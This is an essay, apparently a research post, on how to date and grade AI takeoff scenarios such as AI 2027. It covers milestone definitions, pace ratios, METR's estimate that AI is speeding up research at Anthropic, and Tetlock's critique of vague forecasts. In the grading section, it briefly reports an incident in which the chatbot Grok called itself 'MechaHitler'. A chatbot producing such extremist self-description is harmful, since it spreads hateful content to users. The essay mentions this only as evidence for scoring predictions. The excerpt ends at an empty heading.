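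They thought a million years was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress nearly stopping if the company never got more computing power. They also gave 56 years as the upper end for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the formula gives about six, and 56 can't be right if the upper end for the SIAR's date is 2034.

Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had no time to vary the multipliers in the simulation, which would have widened the ranges further. Their 90% range for the SAR's multiplier was 8 to 139. If the two later multipliers changed in proportion, the formula would put ASI about two years after the SC at the low end of that range and less than four months after it at the high end.

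Other forecasters expected a slower start. Four professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a combined median forecast of 0.55 years from SC to SAR. Three of them also forecast the step from SAR to SIAR, and their median was one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

### If the clock starts later

A reader who expects the SC later than March 2027 can move the whole ladder. With the formula's step lengths, and counting from the middle of the month, the dates would be:

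| SC | SAR | SIAR | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| January 2030 | June 2030 | September 2030 | November 2030 |
| June 2035 | November 2035 | February 2036 | April 2036 |

The last two rows are right only if a takeoff in 2030 or 2035 would go at the same speed as one in 2027. This is doubtful because chips, staff and past research all accumulate over calendar time, so a later takeoff would start with more of them.

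Kokotajlo and Lifland used projections for 2027, when they expected the leading company to have the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. With 5% of that computing power, it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. A company that reached the same milestone in 2035 would probably have far more chips and could run more copies and more experiments.

But more research would also have accumulated by then, which would lengthen the step from SAR to SIAR. In the earlier example, the field had ten years of research behind it when AI matched a median researcher. If it had thirteen, and progress still required the same percentage growth in the total, humans would need about 24 years instead of 19 to complete the step. With the same multipliers, it would take 4.6 months instead of 3.5.

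The SC's arrival date is also evidence about obstacles to further progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles serious enough to prevent a SAR in 2027 would also prevent an SC in 2027, so an SC that year would be evidence that the obstacles were small. An SC in 2035 would not support the same conclusion, because something would have held AI back for eight years and might continue to do so.

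In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast with a model that includes growth in computing power. In this model, early arrivals of the SC tend to go with fast takeoffs. With Lifland's inputs, the feedback loop was at least as strong as in the 2025 forecast in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs in which the SC arrived in 2027. This link comes partly from the team's assumption that rapid improvement in coding usually goes with rapid improvement in research taste.

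Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the link was real. Part of him expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast. Companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to cross the threshold would probably use it inefficiently, so the AI could make quick gains by fixing the waste. Even with the model, he can't settle the question without evidence from an actual takeoff.

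A slow takeoff depends more on the calendar than a fast one does. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4 times a year but held it constant for ten months, leaving out almost a threefold increase. The same assumption would leave out much more over a takeoff lasting several years. A writer can't simply extend the same growth rate either. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that its projected growth in computing power and human labour slows over time.

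In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched the scenario's takeoff to match the slower pace of real events, so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then warned that, leaving aside any speed-up from AI, progress would probably be slower than this, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down. Although their takeoff had started as a set of intervals, they could not move it to a later date without checking what else would have changed by then.

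### A yes-or-no milestone

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, treated the automation of AI research more simply in a set of scenarios for policymakers. It counted the milestone as reached once AI agents could speed up the entire AI R&D process at least threefold, even if no company had deployed them, and did not estimate a multiplier for each stage.

This was one of nine yes-or-no questions. Others were whether one developer was at least a year ahead and whether researchers knew a reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or less relevant to policy. For instance, it discarded sets with an arms race between America and China but no automated research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to make AI a security priority unless research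 was accelerating. It grouped the remaining sets into about ten stories.

With a yes-or-no milestone, a policymaker can compare a future in which AI automates research with one in which it doesn't, without choosing between a multiplier of 5 and one of 25. But a "yes" covers everything from three times to three thousand times the speed, and doesn't indicate how soon superintelligence would follow. CFG considered a separate question about whether a developer had gone from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but left it out of the final nine because it thought such a fast transition would mainly make misalignment more likely.

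The writers still needed a calendar to tell the stories. They drafted each one year by year, and the chapters of CFG's *The future of AI* have headings such as "Mid 2025 – early 2026". In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, and one of them begins a last, enormous training run at the start of 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out. In the other, it produces a much more reliable agent, and within months hackers are using a rival's freely available version.

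CFG also plotted the automation of research as a curve, using scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG started from the best 2024 score, 0.75, and assumed rises of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in its slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. It chose these numbers to illustrate the scenarios, not to predict scores. The curve makes the switch from "no" to "yes" look gradual, as it probably would be in practice.

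### When does the clock start?

People who all say that they are counting from "the automation of AI research" may be counting from different events.

| Starting milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| SC (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) | With 5% of its computing power, a company can run thirty AI agents per human researcher, each coding thirty times as fast as its best coder |
| AC (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
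| SAR (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) | AI has the skill of the best human researcher, with thirty times the speed and thirty times the copies |
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Automated AI R&D (CFG, 2025) | AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast |

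The definition of an Automated Coder (AC) doesn't require the thirtyfold speed or the thirtyfold copies, so a company could have an AC well before it had an SC. The newer definition of the SAR doesn't require them either. CFG's milestone might come earlier than the SC, because it requires only a threefold speedup in software research, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an SC to produce a fivefold one.

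Suppose a scenario has superintelligence arriving ten months after AI automates research. Readers could date that milestone to January 2028, when a company's agents can triple the speed of research; to June 2028, when its managers would rather lose their engineers than their AI; or to February 2029, when it has a full superhuman coder (SC). Superintelligence would then arrive in November 2028, April 2029 or December 2029. With the same forecasts, the choice of milestone moves the arrival date by up to 13 months.

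When forecasters replace a scenario's starting milestone, the intervals counted from the old milestone don't carry over to the new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's ten months to superintelligence began with an SC and a multiplier of 5. An AC is a weaker system and would probably start with a lower multiplier, so reaching superintelligence from there should take longer. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would come within a year of the AC and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. Part of the difference from the ten-month forecast came from a less optimistic model, and part from the earlier starting milestone. Comparing "ten months" directly with "one to three years" would therefore overstate how much the forecasters' views on takeoff had changed.

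In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their headline milestone again, from the AC to the SAR. A writer who wants her scenario to last should therefore define her milestone in full next to the intervals and keep that definition, even after other forecasters adopt a better one.

Even a precisely defined milestone may not give a scenario a precise starting point, because AI systems can acquire the required skills at different times. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each AI system directed a separate coding agent through eight open-ended research problems, so that its own coding ability wouldn't affect the result. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt among those of at least two human experts.

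To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for their experiments as the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, AI had passed human experts in one of the main skills of a SAR. But Sherburn gave the systems their research problems, while human researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gave an early "no" based on a different test, InnovationEval. Both results can be true if AI has mastered only some parts of the job.

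Measuring the overall speed-up doesn't remove the doubt either. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that about half of progress came from software and half from more computing power. If that split still held and AI sped up only the software half, software research would have to be 2.4 times as fast (2.4 and 1 average to 1.7), which is below CFG's threshold of three.

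But METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled from all causes combined, and METR would not have been surprised if it had tripled. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the increase. If progress had tripled and that guess was right, the same calculation would put software research well above CFG's threshold. So in November 2026 it was uncertain whether a scenario that counted from CFG's milestone had already begun.

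### Machines of Loving Grace

Amodei's essay also counts from a milestone, the arrival of powerful AI, but it gives only one interval for the changes that follow, five to ten years. It doesn't divide that interval into dated steps or calculate it from a multiplier that rises over time.

Amodei's best-known example is medicine. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his prediction that AI will let biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" because people would get the century's medical advances within a few years of powerful AI.

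In the takeoff forecast's terms, Amodei's estimate implies a multiplier of about 10, though his ranges allow anything from 5 (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 (100 years in 5). Even 20 is less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier for a SAR, and far below their 2,000 for an ASI. The two estimates are compatible because they concern different work, and clinical trials take years however capable the AI is.

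Amodei's interval is separate from his arrival date, so he could revise one and keep the other. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would put the end of the compressed century between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026 he wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that it could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Counting from early 2027 or early 2028 gives an end between 2032 and 2038. All these dates assume that powerful AI arrives about as soon as he thought possible, which he did not firmly predict.

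His interval is open to the same objection as the steps in the takeoff forecast. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, biologists would already have made some of the century's discoveries without it and would have better laboratories and more data. The remaining problems might take less time, or they might be the hardest ones and take longer.

Amodei defined powerful AI by its abilities and left its design open, so a system with a completely different architecture from today's language models would also start the clock. He thought powerful AI would probably resemble those models, though. This surprised Lockwood, who published notes on Amodei's essay and took it as a strong claim about how far existing methods could go.

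It may also be unclear when to start counting, because his definition lists several abilities that might not arrive together. Suppose a company has a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in 2027 but can't trust it with a month-long project until 2030. A reader who starts counting at the first achievement will expect the medical advances between 2032 and 2037, while one who waits for all the abilities will expect them between 2035 and 2040.

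## Grading a dated scenario as its dates pass

The dates in a calendar-dated scenario pass even if people disagree about what counts as automated research. In *AI 2027*, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. A month later, anyone could check whether a real company had done so, and none had. Its authors graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026 and concluded that reality was moving more slowly than the story. They raised the grade twice that summer. In November they decided that reality had overtaken the story on how much AI speeds up AI research, the variable that drives the plot.

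### From a late date to a pace ratio

In the method Lifland and Kokotajlo described, a forecaster writes a detailed story of the future, waits, and then checks whether events are following it. If they are, she estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story and shifts the rest of her forecast to match.

A pace ratio compares the scenario with reality by dividing the time a change takes in the scenario by the time it actually took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion that October. That rise takes about two months in the scenario and took about six in reality, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

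If reality hasn't reached a predicted value when the grader checks, she has to work out how far along the scenario's path it is. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13. If the scenario's score rises steadily, actual progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

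Ratios this early are sensitive to short delays. A four-month delay to a prediction for June 2025, two months after publication, gives 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The same delay to a prediction for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would give 23 ÷ 27, or 0.85. One late funding round can therefore lower an early grade substantially but have little effect on the grade two years later.

A pace ratio also makes sense only while events follow the scenario's plot. If governments had banned large AI models in 2025, a grader could still have calculated a ratio, but *AI 2027* would not have described the world even with its timeline stretched. The authors therefore also reviewed the 2025 chapters sentence by sentence to judge whether the plot was holding up.

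### The grades for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo put reality at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The individual results varied widely.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | Well behind |
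| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | A curve from the timelines model | 1.04 times the curve's pace | On pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | About where the story started | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| Top company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Closer race |

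The 65% figure depends on the method used to combine these results. Of the 15 numerical predictions, 7 concerned computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging within each category and then across categories gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether one uses means or medians.

The seven compute predictions can greatly affect the overall average. If they averaged 95% of the scenario's pace, an overall average of 75% would mean that the other eight averaged only about 58%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group the predictions by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI. That is a good reason to do so when forecasting capabilities, but someone who wanted to know whether companies were building data centres on schedule would reasonably weight the results differently.

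The result for coding tasks depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The only curve readers had seen in 2025 was on a graph that contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted, or about a third too slow. Compared with the trajectory that the April 2025 model actually produced for a superhuman coder in March 2027, progress was 1.04 times as fast, or roughly on time. The grading includes both figures, along with an estimate that a prediction made with the newer model would have scored somewhere in between.

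The speed-up of research got a low grade because, by February 2026, the authors thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had originally assumed. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the story, which made it look as if there had been no progress. AI's usefulness might still have grown about as fast as they predicted, from a lower starting point.

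Most of the scenario's narrative predictions held up. In the scenario, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but the agents struggle to attract users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it also struggled. Coding agents did better, as the scenario predicted.

The scenario's error about the size of the leading company's lead matters more than an error about a benchmark score. OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. With a lead of two months or less, several companies could automate research at almost the same time, and one company's decision to slow down would have less effect.

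### Stretching the rest of the story

The last step turns the grade into new dates:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace ratio

The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the April 2025 start. At a pace ratio of 0.65, those become 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or December 2027 and June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same result as "late-2027 to mid-2029". The superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, would move to about April 2028.

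The calculation also lengthens the takeoff, from 12 months to more than 18. There is little evidence for this change, because the 2025 grades come from a period when humans did most of the research, and the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly AI improves itself. If the slower pace applied only to the run-up, the takeoff would begin in December 2027, still last a year, and end in December 2028.

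The authors worried about an error in the opposite direction, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down. They set the AI Futures Model to reproduce the stretched takeoff without that slowdown, then added the slowdown back. The takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which would shorten the takeoff again.

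A single grade of 65% therefore puts the end of the takeoff in December 2028, June 2029 or mid-2030, depending on which assumption is used. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the grade alongside other methods and didn't adopt any of these dates as their forecast. Both expected the takeoff to start later than in the adjusted version. Kokotajlo also expected it to be faster, while Lifland expected it to take about as long.

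Some events in a scenario have fixed dates. In the original story, the takeoff ends before the American presidential election of November 2028, but in the 65% version, the election comes midway through the takeoff.

### A faster 2026

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a line to their grading post with a preliminary new figure of about 75%. In mid-August, Lifland and colleagues went through the predictions again and put reality at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The formula gives these dates for each figure:

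| Pace ratio | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category result, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline result, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.70 | Low end, August | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 0.75 | Preliminary result, July | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
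| 0.90 | High end, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The rise from 65% to 75% understates the recent speedup because both figures are averages since April 2025. By the end of 2025, nine months had passed and events had advanced 9 × 0.65, or about 5.9 months, through the story. By the start of July 2026, fifteen months had passed and events had advanced 15 × 0.75, or about 11.3 months. They therefore advanced 5.4 months through the story in the six months between, a pace of 90%.

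A forecaster who uses that recent pace from July onwards, instead of the average, would expect the takeoff to begin in late May 2027 rather than August. This estimate is uncertain because the July figure was preliminary and the two grades drew on different data. An error of five points in either grade would change the recent pace considerably. Still, *AI 2027* describes accelerating progress, which a single average can hide.

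### METR's report on Anthropic

In November the evidence changed more sharply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models for free.

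METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

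The public part of the argument relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

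Readers can't check the rest of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

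### Behind and ahead at the same time

Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up by combining two METR figures, a doubling and AI's 80% share of it. A simple calculation comes close to their estimate. If the causes of the doubling multiply together, AI's share is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. METR would not have found 1.3 or 3 surprising in place of 2, and the same calculation turns those into 1.2 and 2.4.

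They judged that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Five months after October or November 2026 is March or April 2027, around the time OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in the story. The scenario's figure for software research also suggests that the speed-up is ahead of the story. If software accounts for half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up corresponds to software research going about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times in the story by the end of 2026.

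In August the same team had put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both results can be right, because progress can be behind the scenario's schedule overall and still be faster now than the scenario projected. The pace ratio covers all progress since April 2025, including a slow first year, while METR's estimate is closer to the current rate.

The two results also measure different things. The pace ratio combines benchmark scores, company finances, computing power and estimates of AI's usefulness, some of which lag behind improvements in the models or change for unrelated reasons. A company can reach a $500 billion valuation in June or in October with the same models. METR's figure measures how fast one company's models are improving.

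Actual revenue had gone from slightly ahead of the scenario to far ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time at around $65 billion. The scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 and doesn't get past $55 billion until the end of the year.

Feeding the five-month lead back into the stretching formula would be a mistake. In November 2026, 19 months after publication, this one variable had reached the level the scenario gave for month 24, a pace ratio of about 1.26. Applying that ratio to the whole scenario would put the start of the takeoff in August 2026 and superintelligence by June 2027, which is faster than anything Lifland and colleagues forecast.

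For the plot of *AI 2027*, though, the speed-up of research matters more than a missed benchmark, because faster research could quickly make up a delay in revenue or valuation. A company could also match every revenue forecast in the story without causing a takeoff, if its models wrote good software for customers but barely helped its researchers.

### How solid is the speed-up?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that METR's finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Overall progress combines better software with more training compute, so to double the overall pace, AI would have to make software progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

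Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power stays on its old path, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She compared this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

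Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. This is only mild support, because Lifland and colleagues thought in August that Anthropic's employees probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed Cotra's assumption about computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reported. But companies use chips for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli pointed out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong reason to give them more computing power to test their extra ideas. Allowing for this, he put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

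He used a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times R&D compute to the power of 0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5. If the company also doubled its compute for experiments, doubling its labour would be enough.

This objection could erase the five-month lead. With a 50% share, AI contributes a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) to a doubling, and software research would be going about 1.8 times as fast, roughly level with the scenario. The classification is partly a matter of convention, because on Tadepalli's account AI's usefulness is also the reason for buying the extra compute. But it matters for what comes next, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, while new chips take much longer to make and install.

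Another doubt is whether progress sped up steadily or jumped once. If Anthropic made a single large advance and then returned to its old rate, there would be no speed-up left to compare with the scenario's, and the five-month lead would disappear. Even a lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would keep the lead only until about March or April 2027, when the scenario reaches the same figure, so the speed-up would have to keep growing for the lead to last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that public models alone could support a case for one jump, with Claude Mythos. He had always been sceptical of that case and thought Anthropic's unreleased models, which people outside the company cannot test, ruled it out. Including them raised the estimate of the overall speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

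METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but a company's research also includes plenty of other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performed on tasks inside those companies. He compared the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time with the lengths implied by *AI 2027*, and found the scenario's figures 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google.

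If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 111 takes nearly seven doublings, or a little over two years. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario required, so the gap was widening. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded the same kind of prediction at 1.04 times the scenario's pace.

The difference comes mostly from the tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo used METR's tests, which have clear goals and checkable answers, whereas work inside a company is messier. Naam's comparison is evidence against using the trend on those tests to measure how much real research AI can do, and the plot of *AI 2027* depends on real research. It doesn't prove that Lifland and Kokotajlo misjudged the trend itself. METR's evidence from Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that AI is useful outside tests, because Anthropic's models would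 not be improving faster otherwise. The companies and the measurements differ too much for either result to refute the other.

Finally, all of METR's evidence concerns the first part of the takeoff. Tadepalli argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research. They expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to learn skills in fields where data are hard to collect. Being five months ahead on speeding up research is not evidence about whether that delay exists. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, and he still accepted them as evidence about the automation of research.

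### Who does the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, so they had an interest in the result, but they don't seem to have inflated the main number. They chose 65% when a defensible calculation would have given 84%. They also published a spreadsheet of their gradings and pointed out the error in their own graph.

The problem is harder to avoid where the authors supplied both the prediction and the measurement. The speed-up of AI research isn't listed in any company's accounts, so they estimate it from surveys and experiments. In February, their new estimate of the past speed-up lowered their grade. A later revision could raise it just as easily, even if nothing in the world had changed.

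Graders must also choose which real company to compare with a fictional one. OpenBrain has the most revenue, the best models and the fastest research. In reality, the revenue figure for 2025 came from OpenAI, while the larger figure for September 2026 and the evidence of faster research came from Anthropic. Using the leading company on each measure is fair for a prediction such as "the largest AI company earns $38 billion". It is less fair as a test of the whole story, because OpenBrain's advantages reinforce one another inside a single firm.

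Loose wording makes the prose even harder to grade. The scenario predicts that developers will update their models "frequently", and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often. A reader commented on their post that he had imagined something closer to daily or weekly retraining on the latest news, and would have given a B or B minus. He also asked which company they believed was ahead, since they had estimated its lead without naming it.

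The authors decided other unclear cases by the spirit of the prediction. They had written that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They didn't find especially heavy use of this kind, but gave themselves credit because people were letting agents work more independently. They were stricter about an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario says that extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024 have stopped, and a footnote limits this to behaviour that users didn't provoke. Users had provoked only part of Grok's behaviour, and the authors listed the incident as a possible counterexample.

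Some predictions deserve little credit because they were easy. The scenario describes OpenBrain training its model to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. Such passages help a reader follow the story, but counting them as correct predictions makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

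Graders who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a prediction came true, because they read its wording differently. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage. Two years later, the best openly available Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones. A grader who takes "fade" at face value will mark the prediction wrong, while one who reads it as a claim that the very best models would stay proprietary can mark it right. Aschenbrenner's policy advice about guarding AI secrets depends on the first, stronger reading, which is a good reason to grade that one.

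Aschenbrenner also forecast rates, such as how quickly computing power and algorithms would improve each year. A grader can check a rate without waiting for a deadline. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" on a one-off claim can't be used in a pace ratio, so the headline number tends to leave out a scenario's strategic claims.

Comparing other forecasters' results helps put a figure like 65% in context. Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts by experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), company leaders, the public and himself. Most had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic.

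Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks on METR's 80% measure by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

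Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate of these forecasts, even though it had been somewhat too fast. His judgement is only partly independent, because he took the overall pace of 70–90% from the scenario's authors. The revenue comparison was separate from that figure, and it showed that the scenario had been too slow on revenue. He also noted that the authors had picked their most likely year, which came before their median, so a modest delay was roughly what they should have expected.

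A dated scenario doesn't show how long a delay must be to count as a serious miss. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, readers can score those forecasts by checking whether about 70% of the events happen. *AI 2027* gives a single value for each date and no probability. A pace of 0.65 could therefore be an ordinary miss or a serious one, depending on how unsure the authors were about that prediction.

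Good grades for the 2025 predictions also don't automatically mean that the later chapters will be accurate. The scenario became famous for its claims about what happens after AI takes over research, and those claims have not yet been tested. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident either way about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

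## Testing a scenario that counts from a milestone

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because its dates passed, but a milestone-indexed scenario has no dates to check. A forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2028 will be wrong on 1 January 2029 if there is none. A forecast of superintelligence "within a year of automated AI research" can be wrong only if companies automate the research and a year then passes without superintelligence. If they haven't automated it by 2050, or never do, the forecast won't have been proven wrong.

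A forecast that counts from a milestone still makes a claim even if the milestone hasn't arrived. An engineer may warn that a town will flood within an hour if the dam above it breaks, and forty years with an intact dam don't count against her warning. But she can check her calculations against other dams that have broken. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so a forecaster has no past cases to check a scenario against.

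### Tetlock on time frames

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, has long made a similar complaint about pundits. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he said they had learned to look as if they were making risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid future but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so there is "no way of assessing accuracy". He found this understandable, since the world surprises everyone and vagueness protects a pundit's standing with people who already agree. His tournaments require explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods.

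A careful scenario that counts from a milestone states a condition and gives a time frame that starts when the condition is met. But it sets no final date by which anyone can judge whether it was right, and it often gives no probability.

Tetlock also studied how experts respond when their forecasts fail. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, their defences include bad luck, a close call and having been "off on timing". An expert who said a government would fall by 2000 can say in 2001 that it is still going to fall. This excuse seems to be always available to a forecaster who counts from a milestone, because the forecast has no calendar date to miss.

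The charge is only partly fair. A writer who forecasts only the length of a takeoff hasn't predicted when it will start, so she has no missed date to excuse. The charge is fair if she also lets readers believe that the start is near, because she then gets the attention that an early date attracts without the risk of being proved wrong when the date passes. She can avoid this by publishing a separate, dated forecast of the starting milestone.

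Calendar-dated scenarios allow the same excuse. Giving *AI 2027* a pace ratio of 0.65 implies that its story is right but too fast, which is a numerical way of saying "off on timing". But the slowed-down story has new dates, and those can also pass without the predicted events happening.

### Checking the order

A scenario's order of events can turn out wrong regardless of when they happen. If AI surpassed the best doctors, lawyers and engineers while it still couldn't do AI research, a scenario that starts with automated research would have failed.

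Part of the order is true by definition, however. A TED-AI has to beat top experts at AI research, among other tasks, so a company could hardly build one without automating research first or at the same time. A superintelligence has to be better than a TED-AI. Forecasters therefore deserve no credit for putting those steps in the right order. The informative predictions are about steps whose order the definitions leave open, such as whether AI takes over coding before it takes over choosing what to research.

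Some evidence already fits the order in the AI Futures Project's ladder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of all six kinds, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. This is weak support for the ladder because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a decision about what to try next takes far fewer words than the code to try it.

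### Checking the steps

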